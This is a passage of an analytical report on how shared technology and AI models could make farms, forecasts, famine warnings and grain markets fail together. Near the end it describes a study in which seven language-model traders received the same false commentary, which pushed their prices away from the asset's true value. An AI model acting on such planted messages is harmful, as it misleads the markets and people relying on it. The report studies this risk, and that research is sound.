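To estimate the regional total, the team multiplied the 158,315 farms with satellite guidance in 12 Midwestern states by the share whose correction service failed. They could not find the services' market shares, so they tried 25% and 75%. Griffin (2025), the summary of a conference poster, gives losses between $53 million and $1.29 billion. The full report gives a wider range, from $70 million to $1.7 billion. The unknown market share accounts for a factor of three in that wider range, the length of the delay for a factor of six, and planter size for the rest. Press reports gave a figure of $500 million in 2024 and have since given more than $1 billion. Both fall within the wider range, and no measurement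 supports one over the other.

The top of the range is a loss of 424 million bushels, less than 3% of a national crop of about 15 billion. The average maize yield that year was a record. Timing limited the losses, because by 12 May farmers had planted about half of the country's maize, from 22% in North Dakota to 72% in Missouri, and those fields lost nothing.

The storm showed that farms that differ in other ways can fail together when they share an input. Growers with different machines, soils and seed stopped within hours of one another because they needed the same satellite signals. Castillo (2024) reports in *This spring's solar storm could cost American farms $500 million* that farmers with mechanical row markers, arms that scratch a line in the soil for the next pass, were unaffected. But satellite steering has let farmers buy planters too wide for such markers, so those farmers cannot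 simply go back to the old method when they lose the signal. In 2010, Griffin estimated that losing satellite guidance for a whole season would cost the Midwest $500 million. A four-hour loss in 2024 may have cost as much.

The risk remains. Since 2000, six days of severe geomagnetic storms have fallen in the main planting weeks. Four of those days were in 2005, when guidance covered less than a fifth of the planted area. Experts told MPR News in June 2026 that farmers had made no widespread upgrades since the storm.

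### How a fertiliser error would travel

A slightly wrong fertiliser dose is hard to notice, unlike a lost satellite signal. A typical recommendation service combines a soil map with a model trained to reproduce the best doses from past field trials, which serve as its training labels. The service then writes a prescription, a digital map with a dose for each patch of the field, and the spreader follows it.

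| Step | Example of a fault | Who shares the error | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil map | The map overstates the nitrogen that one soil type supplies | Every user on that soil | Soil samples from the field |
| Training labels | Most of the trials took place in dry years | All users, and users of any rival that learned from the same trials | New trials in wetter years |
| Model | An update lowers the dose for late-sown maize | All users who sow late | Running the old and new versions side by side before release |
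| Prescription | The software writes pounds per acre and the spreader reads kilograms per hectare | All users with that combination | Comparing the fertiliser used with the amount planned |
| Machine | A worn part makes the spreader run light | One farm, unless the fault is in the maker's software | Weighing what the spreader delivers |

The faults in the table are hypothetical. I found no report of a recommendation service giving thousands of farms the wrong dose at once. No driver would notice the unit mistake from the cab, because it would make a dose of 180 pounds an acre only 11% too low.

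The labels deserve the most suspicion, because nobody observes the best dose directly. Researchers apply several doses, weigh the harvests and fit a curve. If yield follows Y = a + bN − cN², where N is the nitrogen dose, and a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as r kilograms of grain, the most profitable dose is

$$N^*=\frac{b-r}{2c}.$$

With plausible values for maize, in kilograms per hectare, of a = 6,000, b = 45, c = 0.11 and r = 5, the best dose is 182 kilograms and the yield is about 10.5 tonnes. If the trials understate b by 10%, the recommended dose drops to 161 kilograms, about 11% too low, on every farm that uses the service.

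On the same curve, a dose 11% too low reduces yield by about 1.4%, which is too little to cause a famine. Applying half the right amount would reduce yield by 13%, but a dealer who suddenly sold half the usual tonnage would ask why. The errors that go unnoticed therefore mostly do little harm in a single season. Errors in other kinds of advice can do more harm. A fungicide applied ten days late may fail to save a crop from blight, and a wrong sowing date cannot be changed afterwards.

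A test in the field is a better check than a rival app. A farmer can give one strip plenty of nitrogen. If the rest of the crop looks paler than the strip in June, the dose was too low, and there may still be time to add more. A strip in each of a few hundred fields would also let the supplier separate a common error from local ones, as Belgaid's fertiliser model does in theory.

### Locked machines, gluts and resistant weeds

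Manufacturers can connect to modern farm machinery over the mobile network to repair faults or stop engines. In 2022, after Russian troops looted a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, Ukraine, somebody remotely locked the stolen machines, which were unusable when they arrived in Chechnya. In May of that year, a ransomware attack on AGCO, which makes Fendt and Massey Ferguson tractors, halted some of its factories during the planting season.

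The risk of a faulty update or hostile lock disabling a whole fleet remains an inference, but Griffin and colleagues' yield table allows a rough estimate of the losses. Suppose it stopped half the Midwest's planters for a week in early May, with 32% of the maize planted, as in 2024. If the remaining fields on those farms were all planted a week late, at a yield penalty of 4 to 10 percentage points, the region would lose between 1.4% and 3.4% of its maize. A month-long lock would be far worse, and farmers could not borrow working machines from neighbours who used the same brand.

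Identical advice on what to grow could do harm even if the model was right about the market it observed. Suppose 30% of a region's onion growers follow advice to plant 20% more, which raises supply by 6%. If a price cut of 10% leads shoppers to buy only 3% more, the price must fall by about 20% to clear the crop. Growers as a group then earn roughly 15% less, and those who never saw the advice also lose income.

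Economists have described such gluts since the 1930s, when they modelled how farmers who plant according to last year's price swing between producing too much and too little. The claim that AI advice would cause similar swings is an inference from this theory. The danger is greatest for perishable crops in local markets, since surplus maize can be stored or shipped elsewhere. Low onion prices do not threaten food security at first, but the shortage that follows when growers give up the crop might. A supplier could reduce the problem by including its own users' planting plans in its price forecast, but it would still not know what its rivals were recommending.

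Pesticide resistance has the best historical evidence of the three. From 1996, American farmers adopted soya, cotton and maize that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate, and many came to rely almost entirely on it for weed control. By the mid-2000s, glyphosate no longer killed some Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed, in Georgia, and resistant weeds then spread across much of the country's cropland. AI played no part in this and is still not widely used in pest control. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer found that 17% of dealers used predictive models for pest infestations.

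Would more varied advice help? Suppose one weed in a million resists a spray that kills 95% of the others, and weeds mix freely between farms. If every farm uses that spray, the ratio of resistant to ordinary weeds rises 20-fold each season.

| What farmers do | When resistant weeds become the majority |
|---|---|
| All use the same spray every season | season 5 |
| Half use it every season, half always use a second spray that kills both kinds | season 6 |
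| All alternate between the two sprays | season 9 |
| Half use the first spray, half do not spray | season 22 |

Having farmers use different chemicals gains only one season in this simple model, while having them all follow the same rotation gains four. Leaving half the fields unsprayed works best against resistance but gives up too much of the crop. American rules for insect-resistant maize use a milder version, requiring growers to plant some ordinary maize so that susceptible insects survive. Because pests move between farms, one AI model that gave everyone the same good rotation could do better than many that each favoured a different chemical. The harm comes when one AI model tells every farm each year to use whatever works best at the time.

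### Why farms would not all go wrong together

Fields differ in soil, slope, rainfall and history, so a shared model rarely makes the same error everywhere. Farmers differ too, and many ignore software recommendations. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* notes that many producers prefer advice from human experts even when automated tools are accurate. The MorganMyers survey found high distrust of AI even among farmers who thought it was promising.

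Studies more often survey farmers' opinions of digital advice than measure what they do with it. In six experiments in Kenya and Rwanda, researchers sent farmers text messages recommending specific inputs and then tracked purchases. The messages raised the odds of following the advice by about 22%. If 20% of farmers would have bought the input anyway, the messages would raise that share to about 23%, so most recipients would not have changed what they bought. These were smallholders receiving simple messages, and a large farm that pays for an advice service probably follows it more often.

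When fewer farms follow a shared recommendation, an error in it causes a proportionally smaller regional loss. The nitrogen dose that was 11% too low came from a service that covers 30% of a region's maize. If half of its users follow the recommendation, the region loses about 0.2% of its maize yield, much less than it would lose in an ordinary dry spell.

This protection is weaker where the advice goes straight into a machine. A farmer who ignores a text message about nitrogen may never look at the prescription map that a farm retailer has loaded into the spreader, and retailers spread most of the fertiliser they sell. For now, retailers are slowing the adoption of AI advice, since they trust AI less than farmers do and are less likely to recommend it soon, according to AgWired. But a retail chain that decided to adopt AI could switch all its shops to one model in a season, and its customers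 might not know.

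## Do forecasting models from different developers make the same mistakes?

A maize grower in Iowa and a grain buyer in Egypt may pay different companies for weather forecasts and still get the same error, because nearly all AI weather models were trained on the same record of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces that record, which is called ERA5.

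ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model of the atmosphere. It gives hourly temperature, wind and humidity for the whole globe, even where nobody took a measurement. Stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites never cover the whole planet at once, so ECMWF fills the gaps with its forecasting model. The system works through the past in twelve-hour windows. In each window, the model makes a short forecast, the system adjusts it to fit the observations from those hours, and the adjusted state becomes the starting point for the next forecast. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast*, put the number of observations at about 0.75 million a day in 1979 and 24 million in 2019.

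To train an AI weather model, developers need decades of data, without gaps, on how one state of the atmosphere follows another. ERA5 provides this for free, and Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) report in *MAUSAM* that practically all AI weather models train on it, wholly or partly. Some developers then refine their models on ECMWF's newer and more detailed forecasts, which come from the same family of physical models as ERA5.

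A mistake in ERA5 could therefore affect many forecasts at once. Christensen and colleagues found one by accident while studying GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model. On about 7% of mornings in 2014–16, ERA5 was typically about 3°C too warm over an area of the Ethiopian Highlands about 1,000 kilometres wide. A cluster of weather stations there often skips the 9 a.m. report and sends one at noon, when it is hotter. ERA5 treats the noon reading as a morning one. A quality check rejects most of these readings, but some pass, and the region has so few stations that a handful of readings can change the estimated temperatures across the whole area.

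GraphCast mostly did not reproduce the mistake. On ordinary mornings its forecasts for the region were only 0.14°C too warm. The false readings affected few days and did not fit the temperatures higher up, which probably made them easier to disregard. A constant error would be harder to detect, because nothing in the training data would contradict it.

Comparing forecasts with instrument readings is a better test than comparing them with ERA5. Gupta and colleagues checked seven AI models against 458 Indian weather stations and found errors 15–45% larger than when the same forecasts were compared with ERA5. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since a station measures one spot and a model predicts the average over a square about 25 kilometres wide. Still, a developer who tests only against ERA5 will underestimate the errors that farmers experience. The team also examined rain forecasts from three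 models. All three overestimated light rain, underestimated heavy rain, and missed a burst of extreme rain in Kerala at the end of July.

### How much error ten models share

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten AI weather models of very different designs, each run from 30 starting dates across the four seasons. It mainly compares their forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 kilometres up, because the flow at that level steers large weather systems.

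For model m, let e_m be its error, the forecast minus the ERA5 value at each point on the map. Let ē be the average of the errors of all M models, and let ε_m = e_m − ē be the part peculiar to model m. The team's Error Consensus Ratio is

$$\mathrm{ECR}=\frac{\langle\|\bar e\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|\bar e\|^2\rangle+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\langle\|\varepsilon_m\|^2\rangle},$$

where the brackets mean that one squares the errors and averages them over the globe. The ratio is 1 if all the models make identical errors. If ten models made independent errors of equal size, it would be 0.1, because ten random errors never cancel completely.

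The measured ratio was about 0.50 one day ahead and about 0.60 five days ahead, peaked at 0.62 around eight days ahead, and was 0.59 at 15 days. For temperature near the ground, which matters more to farmers, it was 0.56 one day ahead and stayed above 0.53.

The two terms in the denominator add up to the average squared error of a single model, so the ratio also measures how much a user gains by averaging all ten forecasts. At a ratio of 0.60, averaging reduces the typical error by 23%, whereas averaging ten independent models would reduce it by 68%. By the variance formula for correlated errors, averaging the ten models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones.

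Garg and colleagues attribute much of the shared error to the atmosphere itself. Small errors in the starting state double every 1.5 to 2.3 days, and no model can correct for conditions that nobody observed. Ten models that each made the best possible forecast from the same starting data would all make the same error, and the ratio would be 1. A high ratio can therefore result from good models as well as from shared faults. Including physics-based models would have helped distinguish these causes, but the team deliberately left them out to study AI models alone.

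For weather patterns smaller than about 800 kilometres, models of different designs made less similar errors than models of the same design. Using models of different designs therefore protects better against a bad forecast for one district than against one for a continent.

The source of a shared error does not change how much farmers and importers lose, but it determines the remedy. A model trained on other data could avoid a mistake that other models learned from ERA5, but it would still face the limits that chaos places on forecasting. National weather services already depended on a few global physics-based models before AI models existed.

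### Record heat and cold

Crops suffer most from extremes, such as a late frost or a heatwave during flowering. Garg and colleagues tested their ten models on two heatwaves and two severe cold spells, including the Texas freeze of February 2021. The forecasts underestimated the extremes, generally by more the further the temperature was from normal. Five days ahead, each additional standard deviation of cold added between 0.34 and 0.56 standard deviations to the underestimate, compared with at most about 0.28 for heat. ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, had almost none of this bias in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, but its bias was about 0.44 in both cold spells.

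Much of the shortfall arises because many developers train their models to minimise the average squared error. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30°C or 40°C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 35°C, which will not happen. A model trained this way forecasts the average of the plausible outcomes, so it understates extremes. Record-breaking events are even harder to forecast, because the training data contain nothing like them.

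A model that issues many forecasts, each a different plausible outcome, avoids part of this problem. In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues tested two such models from Google against ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. They used land temperatures in 2022 and counted a heat record as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in the set. The physics-based set missed 39–45% of records, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were. WeatherNext 2 missed 9–17%, and WeatherGen missed 11–21%.

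The AI models' advantage was smaller when forecasts were compared with thermometer readings. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI models missed 50–52% of records and the physics-based set missed 62–63%. A standard statistical correction also reduced the physics-based forecasts' misses on the gridded data to 9–16%, though the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes.

The two studies are compatible because Garg and colleagues measured the average shortfall, while Wessel and colleagues measured whether the range of forecasts included the record. A farmer whose app shows only one number may still get the average, which understates the extreme, even if some of the model's forecasts reach it. Wessel and colleagues covered only heat in one year, so their result does not show whether the forecasts also capture extreme cold, where the AI shortfalls were largest, or extreme rain.

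The study also contains the clearest evidence that training data affect errors on extremes. For 2022, ECMWF's operational data contain 795,818 cases of record heat and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. An AI model trained on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based forecasts when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all when scored against the operational data. Models trained on the same dataset therefore learn the same version of where heat records occurred.

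### India's monsoon forecasts

India has sent AI weather forecasts directly to more farmers than any other country. Most of its farmers sow their main crop when the monsoon arrives. They used to hear that the rains had reached the southern tip of the country, then wait for them to move north. In 2025 the agriculture ministry worked with a team led by the University of Chicago, which tested seven forecasting models on nearly 60 monsoon seasons. The best were AIFS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines machine learning with physics. The team blended the two with 125 years of rain records from the India Meteorological Department to produce local odds for the start of the rains up to 30 days ahead.

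The ministry sent the forecasts by text message to 38,845,214 farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Precision Development (2025), the charity that designed the messages, reports that the updates were weekly. The 2025 monsoon reached the south early, advanced for about a week and then stopped for nearly three weeks. The university and the charity, which both worked on the programme, say the forecasts predicted the pause.

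PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports that 31–52% of the farmers surveyed changed their sowing or land preparation. If that held for everyone who received the messages, 12 to 20 million farmers would have acted on one forecast. The true number is probably lower. The telephone survey covered only the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar and relied on what farmers said they did. The text-message experiments in Kenya and Rwanda, which tracked purchases, found a much smaller response.

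If a forecast puts the start of the monsoon too early, farmers may sow after a first shower, only for the rain to stop. In *India’s AI monsoon predictions ‘inspire investment’* (2025), the plant physiologist Arun Shanker lists the consequences as dead seedlings, a second sowing and lost time in the season. If the forecast is too late, farmers miss the early rains, and the crop may run out of moisture before the grain fills. When millions of farmers make the same mistake, they also need replacement seed in the same week.

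Giving odds limits this risk because farmers have different amounts to lose. Suppose a farmer who sows now instead of waiting gains G if the rains continue and loses L if they stop. Sowing now is better on average when the probability of continued rain is above L/(G+L). For a farmer with cheap home-saved seed, L might be half of G, which makes the threshold one in three. For a farmer who bought hybrid seed on credit, L might be three times G, which makes it three in four. A forecast of 60% would lead the farmer with home-saved seed to sow and the farmer with hybrid seed to wait, so they would not both lose if the rains stopped. A message that gave only the most likely date might lead both to sow.

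Blending two equally skilled models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 gives an average error only 13% smaller than that of either model alone. AIFS and NeuralGCM both learned from ERA5, so their errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. The department's rain records come from gauges and do not depend on either model, so they are a useful check on a forecast far outside the usual range of dates. But including them also pulls the forecast towards an ordinary season, which is unhelpful in a year as unusual as 2025.

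*IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that the Meteorological Department launched an AI monsoon system in mid-May 2026. On 15 May it forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, five days earlier than usual, according to *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). *Monsoon* (2026), a Deccan Chronicle editorial, put the arrival about five days beyond the forecast's four-day margin of error, or around 4 June. By 24 June rainfall was 43% below normal, and *43% Less Rain* (Srivastava, 2026) counted 315 vulnerable districts. Saha and colleagues describe a shrinking sowing window for farmers with little irrigation and weak local advice.

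The department has forecast the Kerala arrival since 2005, traditionally with a statistical model separate from the AI system, so the missed date is not evidence against that system. It is not yet clear how well the AI system's local forecasts did in 2026. A single official date can mislead a whole country without any AI, and a forecast that combines several sources and gives probabilities should do so less often.

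The Chicago team's partners plan to extend such forecasts to 30 countries by the end of 2027, starting with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria. Many of these countries have far fewer weather stations and shorter rain records than India, so their forecasters will have less independent evidence to correct the AI models. One such country is Ethiopia, where ERA5 contains false morning temperatures.

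### Hunger that climate data cannot show

Forecasts can also fail together because the models all lack the same information. The Horn of Africa model that missed the Tigray famine, as HLPE-FSN reported, learned mainly from climate data. Rains were good in much of northern Ethiopia in 2020, but war broke out in November, at harvest time. Soldiers destroyed or looted crops, drove people from their homes and blocked aid. By June 2021 an official assessment put more than 350,000 people in the most severe category of hunger. Satellite images of green fields in September could not show who would be able to eat the harvest.

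More models of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose hunger in a district is aD + bW, where D measures drought and W measures war. Even if a model with data only on drought estimates the coefficient a perfectly, it will be wrong by bW. Every other model with the same inputs will have the same error, and so will their average. Tests on past seasons may not reveal this error, because drought caused many of the region's earlier hunger crises and the model would have predicted those well.

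Adding conflict data, which showed early signs of the crisis, would help but would not fully solve the problem. Wars differ in whether they close roads and markets, and there are few past cases to learn from. War also disrupts data collection, as in Tigray, where phone and internet connections failed for months and field staff could not report.

Famine warning also depends on a common source of funding, because the FEWS NET warning system relies on the United States government. When the government halted foreign aid in January 2025, FEWS NET went offline for about five months. Agencies that used it all lost its outlooks at once, and researchers who train models on its classifications stopped getting new data.

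### Asking several language models

An analyst who worries about a missing factor might ask several language models, and a farmer might check one assistant's advice with another. Either check is useful only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

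In the study, models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buyers tend to choose the most accurate models, so they may be choosing the ones most likely to fail together. Models that graded other models' answers also tended to overrate those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted the mistakes that both made.

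These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and err independently, both fail on 1% of questions. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter standard, estimating from other models how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested whether 38 models that write differently also make different mistakes, and measured differences in writing by how much a file-compression program could shorten two models' responses when it stored them together. Models with less similar text shared somewhat fewer errors. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong majority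 answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain was modest partly because the models, though from 20 providers, differed so little.

A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than relying on one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% right, and the majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

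Part of this result comes from weak models outvoting strong ones, since the worst got only 57.7% right. The majority vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so someone who did not know which model was best would usually have done better by following the vote. But the average model was right 75% of the time, and 15 independent models of that accuracy would have had a correct majority on about 98% of questions. Colombian law is far from farming, but like local crop advice, it depends on local knowledge that is probably scarce in models' training text.

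At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that if the models are all wrong on a question with probability β, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more often than 1 − β. Here β was 1.6%, so a perfect method of picking would have beaten the best model by 7.9 percentage points. Voting lost 6.2 points because it gives no way of telling when the minority is right.

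*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* also shows that correlations between pairs of models can make a large group look safer than it is. If there is a small share of questions that every model gets wrong, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairs will underestimate how often all the models fail together, and beyond some group size the underestimate grows with each model added. The same would hold for a mill's suppliers if a small share of events stopped all of them at once.

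Other ways of combining models have also done little to improve accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether an answer was correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Letting the judges debate reduced accuracy, apparently because a confident wrong verdict could persuade a judge that had been right.

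Waiting for a majority of models to agree is not always the best rule for acting. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models. Shared errors can change the best threshold, which also depends on which mistake is worse. An aid agency that fears missing a famine more than raising a false alarm might investigate when three out of ten models predict famine. That rule would not have helped in Tigray if all ten had been trained only on weather data.

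## Could trading algorithms turn a small shock into a food price crisis?

A shared forecasting error can raise food costs for people who never saw the forecast, because traders act on forecasts and their trades move grain prices. Many of these prices originate on futures exchanges, especially in Chicago. A futures contract is a standard agreement to buy or sell a commodity, such as 5,000 bushels of wheat, at a set price on a later date. Most traders close their contracts before that date and never handle any grain, but buyers and sellers of real crops use futures prices as a guide.

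### How a futures price reaches farms, mills and importers

A grain elevator, a business that buys and stores farmers' crops, sets its bid by adjusting the futures price for local supply and transport. Maize for December delivery closed at $4.64 a bushel on 21 October 2026, according to Morningstar's *Wheat Futures Drop as Funds Keep Shedding Long Positions* (2026), so an elevator bidding 30 cents below futures would have paid farmers $4.34. Mills buy wheat by the same formula. They often buy futures months ahead too, so that if wheat prices rise, the profit on the futures covers the extra cost. Exporters quote many sales to importing countries as a futures price plus a premium for quality and freight.

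Futures and cash prices sometimes fail to converge. IATP, an American farm policy institute, cites data from 18 Kansas grain elevators showing an average gap between the two of 30 cents a bushel in 2008–12, and 83 cents in 2011. The elevators doubled what they charged for forward contracts, which fix a farmer's price before harvest.

How long a price spike lasts matters more than how high it goes. In October 2026 wheat cost $6.28 a bushel, or about $231 a tonne. If that price rose by 50% for ten minutes, a country that imports 10 million tonnes a year would lose nothing unless it bought wheat in those minutes. If the rise lasted six months, the country would pay about $580 million more.

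A price spike of a few days can still do damage through margin, the cash that exchanges require from traders as security. A grain elevator that holds a million bushels usually sells futures for the same amount to protect itself against a fall in price. If the price rises by $1 a bushel, its grain gains a million dollars in value, but the elevator must pay the exchange a million dollars at once and cannot collect the gain until it sells the grain. An elevator that runs out of credit may stop buying from farmers.

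Exchanges also ask traders for larger security deposits, called margins, when prices swing. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reported in 2023 that CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, considers past and expected volatility when it sets margins. CME planned to move farm contracts to a more automated system that can change margins more often, so many traders could need extra cash in the same week.

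### How much of the trading is automated

The latest official US figures on automated futures trading by volume cover November 2016 to October 2018. In that period, automated systems accounted for 55.2% of the volume in grain and oilseed futures, up from 49.0% in the two years before, and 59.5% in livestock futures, up from 45.8% (Haynes and Roberts 2019, *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*).

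The automated share is higher when measured by trades instead of contracts, probably because automated orders are smaller. Gizmodo's *The vast majority of all futures trading is now automated* describes another CFTC study of the same period, in which livestock was the only market with less than 70% of trades automated. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* gives a later estimate that algorithms account for more than 70% of futures trading overall, but it has no separate figure for grain.

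Most of this software need not be AI. A simple program that splits a merchant's large order into a hundred small ones counts as automated trading. Haynes and Roberts also found that automated traders often closed a position within a minute of opening it, while manual traders held theirs much longer. Traders who hold positions for minutes can cause a sudden price jump, but they have no lasting position that could keep prices high for months.

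Funds that hold positions for weeks or months matter more for food prices, and many now pay for better weather forecasts. *Hedge funds paying up to 1m for weather modelers* (PropertyCasualty360, 2025) lists Squarepoint Capital, Jane Street and DV Trading among firms that recently hired weather experts. Fortune (2024) cites a report that a 20-person forecasting team helped the hedge fund Citadel earn billions of dollars in commodities. If these teams start from the same AI weather models, or from the ERA5 weather record used to train them, their trades may share errors. Harun Dogo, an analyst at the investment firm TCW, told Worth that widely used weather models make some positions expensive because everybody reaches the same conclusion.

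Grain merchants mostly describe using AI for operations. Cargill's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions using it to blend grain in Brazil and predict how long lorries will wait at its plants. Louis Dreyfus, another large merchant, wants to use data from its physical supply chain to improve trading decisions, its innovation chief, Ioana Matei, said in S&P Global's *Asian commodity firms accelerate AI adoption amid challenges* (2025). She also discussed what junior traders should learn before they use tools that make automatic recommendations. Neither company reports letting a model trade grain unsupervised.

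Nobody outside these firms knows which models they use. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used public filings to test whether funds that use AI behave more alike. It classified 1,067 investment advisers by whether their brochures mentioned AI in investment research or decisions, then compared their funds. The returns of AI-disclosing funds did not move together more closely than those of other funds. In three periods of market stress, AI-disclosing funds overlapped more in what they sold, by 2 to 4 percentage points, but each estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

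The result is weak evidence in either direction. A second AI model that applied the same rule to the brochures often disagreed with the first about which advisers disclosed AI. Meng and Chen's selling data also cover shares rather than grain. Meng and Chen argue that supervisors would need to know which model each firm used, since when, for which decisions, and how often people overrode it.

### From a common signal to a rush for the exit

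Trading programs can amplify a small shock. Funds that use similar signals take similar positions. When the price moves against them, they sell at similar points, which moves the price further. Other firms normally offer to buy, but when prices move fast, many withdraw their offers to avoid losses. Each sale then moves the price more than it would on a quiet day.

Suppose funds hold 40,000 contracts and will sell them all if the price falls far enough, and that every 10,000 contracts sold lower the price by 1%. Bad news first lowers the price by 1%. Let g be the further fall, in percentage points, that results from the selling after each fall of one point. The total fall is

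$$1+g+g^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}\quad\text{per cent, for } g<1.$$

If the funds' exit points are spread evenly over a fall of 20%, they sell 2,000 contracts per point, so g is 0.2. If the exit points all lie within a fall of 5%, they sell 8,000 per point and g is 0.8. When half the usual buyers withdraw, each sale moves the price twice as far. In the 5% case, g then rises to 1.6, and the fall ends only when the funds have nothing left to sell.

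| Buyers in the market | Exit points spread over a 20% fall | Exit points within a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number | 1.25% | 5% |
| Half the usual number | 1.7% | 9% |

The funds own the same number of contracts in every case. The difference between 1.25% and 9% comes from how similar their exit rules are and how many buyers stay in the market.

Falling prices hurt farmers, but funds can also cause a rise that hurts shoppers when they have bet on falling prices and must buy contracts back. In April 2019 funds held a record bet against maize. Rain then delayed American planting, and the price rose by about 30% between mid-May and mid-June, partly because funds were buying back their contracts. The price fell back in August, when a government report showed that farmers had planted more than traders expected.

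Funds made a milder retreat in 2026. *Commodity markets expected to remain volatile as funds hold record long positions* (White, 2026) reported in September that funds had never bet so heavily on rising prices. By early November, maize and soybean prices had fallen for most of two months, and *Funds continue to liquidate long positions in grain markets* (Magnuson, 2026) reported that funds were still selling. Neither report mentions AI, and the funds sold over weeks, with no sudden collapse.

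A rush to close positions may be getting harder for the market to absorb, though. FIA (2026), the futures industry's trade association, reports that 25.2% more agricultural futures and options contracts were open in June 2026 than a year earlier, while trading volume in the first half of the year grew by only 3.5%. If all holders tried to close their positions at once, they would have to trade many more contracts in a market that is only slightly more active.

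The risk also depends on which signal the algorithms follow. In a simulated market, *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026) compared traders who follow recent price changes with traders who follow the balance of buying and selling. Only the price followers produced a reliably self-reinforcing loop, because they respond to a price that their own orders move.

### Evidence from real markets

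The long-term record is reassuring about ordinary trading days. The CFTC (2019) summarised a staff study of 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018. Automated trading rose every year, but the volatility of end-of-day prices did not follow the same trend.

Critics at IATP object that many disruptions happen during the day, and closing prices don't show a crash that reverses by the afternoon. The years studied were also mostly a time of plentiful grain, so the study provides little evidence of how programs would trade in a shortage. Still, an effect that disappears by the close cannot raise food prices for months.

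Xu (2026), in *Taming Volatility, Feeding Crashes*, used detailed order data for maize and soybean meal futures in Dalian, China. Algorithmic trading lowered ordinary volatility, but it made extreme falls in each contract more likely to coincide with extreme falls in farm futures generally. NTU Singapore (2026) describes a study with similar results for shares. Computer-driven trading made shares easier to buy and sell, but it spread extreme losses when trades were crowded.

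If these results carry over to Chicago, studies of average volatility would underestimate the risk. A trader could conclude from years of calmer prices that automation had made the market safer, even though maize and soybeans had become more likely to crash together.

### Seven language models in a simulated market

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI traders act alike by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the team averaged its answers.

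They then used a linear regression to remove the part of each order that responded to the gap between price and value. The remainder is everything else, such as trend following. As with the farms' fertiliser errors, the correlated part of the remainders does not cancel out, so the variance of their average cannot fall below a certain level however many traders join.

The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5. By the formula for correlated sources, even a large number of such traders would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

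The correlation was higher between more capable models, as measured by general tests of knowledge and users' ratings. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the trend rests on little data. The remainders are also not necessarily mistakes. If every model sensibly bought less in a volatile market, that shared caution would add to the measured correlation.

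The team next simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. Copies of one AI model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As AI traders replaced the random ones, the price followed the true value more closely. When all traders were AI, the average pricing error was 1.33 points with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously.

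Then the team gave every trader the same false commentary. In each round, eight messages claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Orders had pushed the price in the right direction 100% of the time when the commentary was mixed and harmless, but with the false messages they did so only 68% of the time for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42%, worse than chance, for Sonnet.

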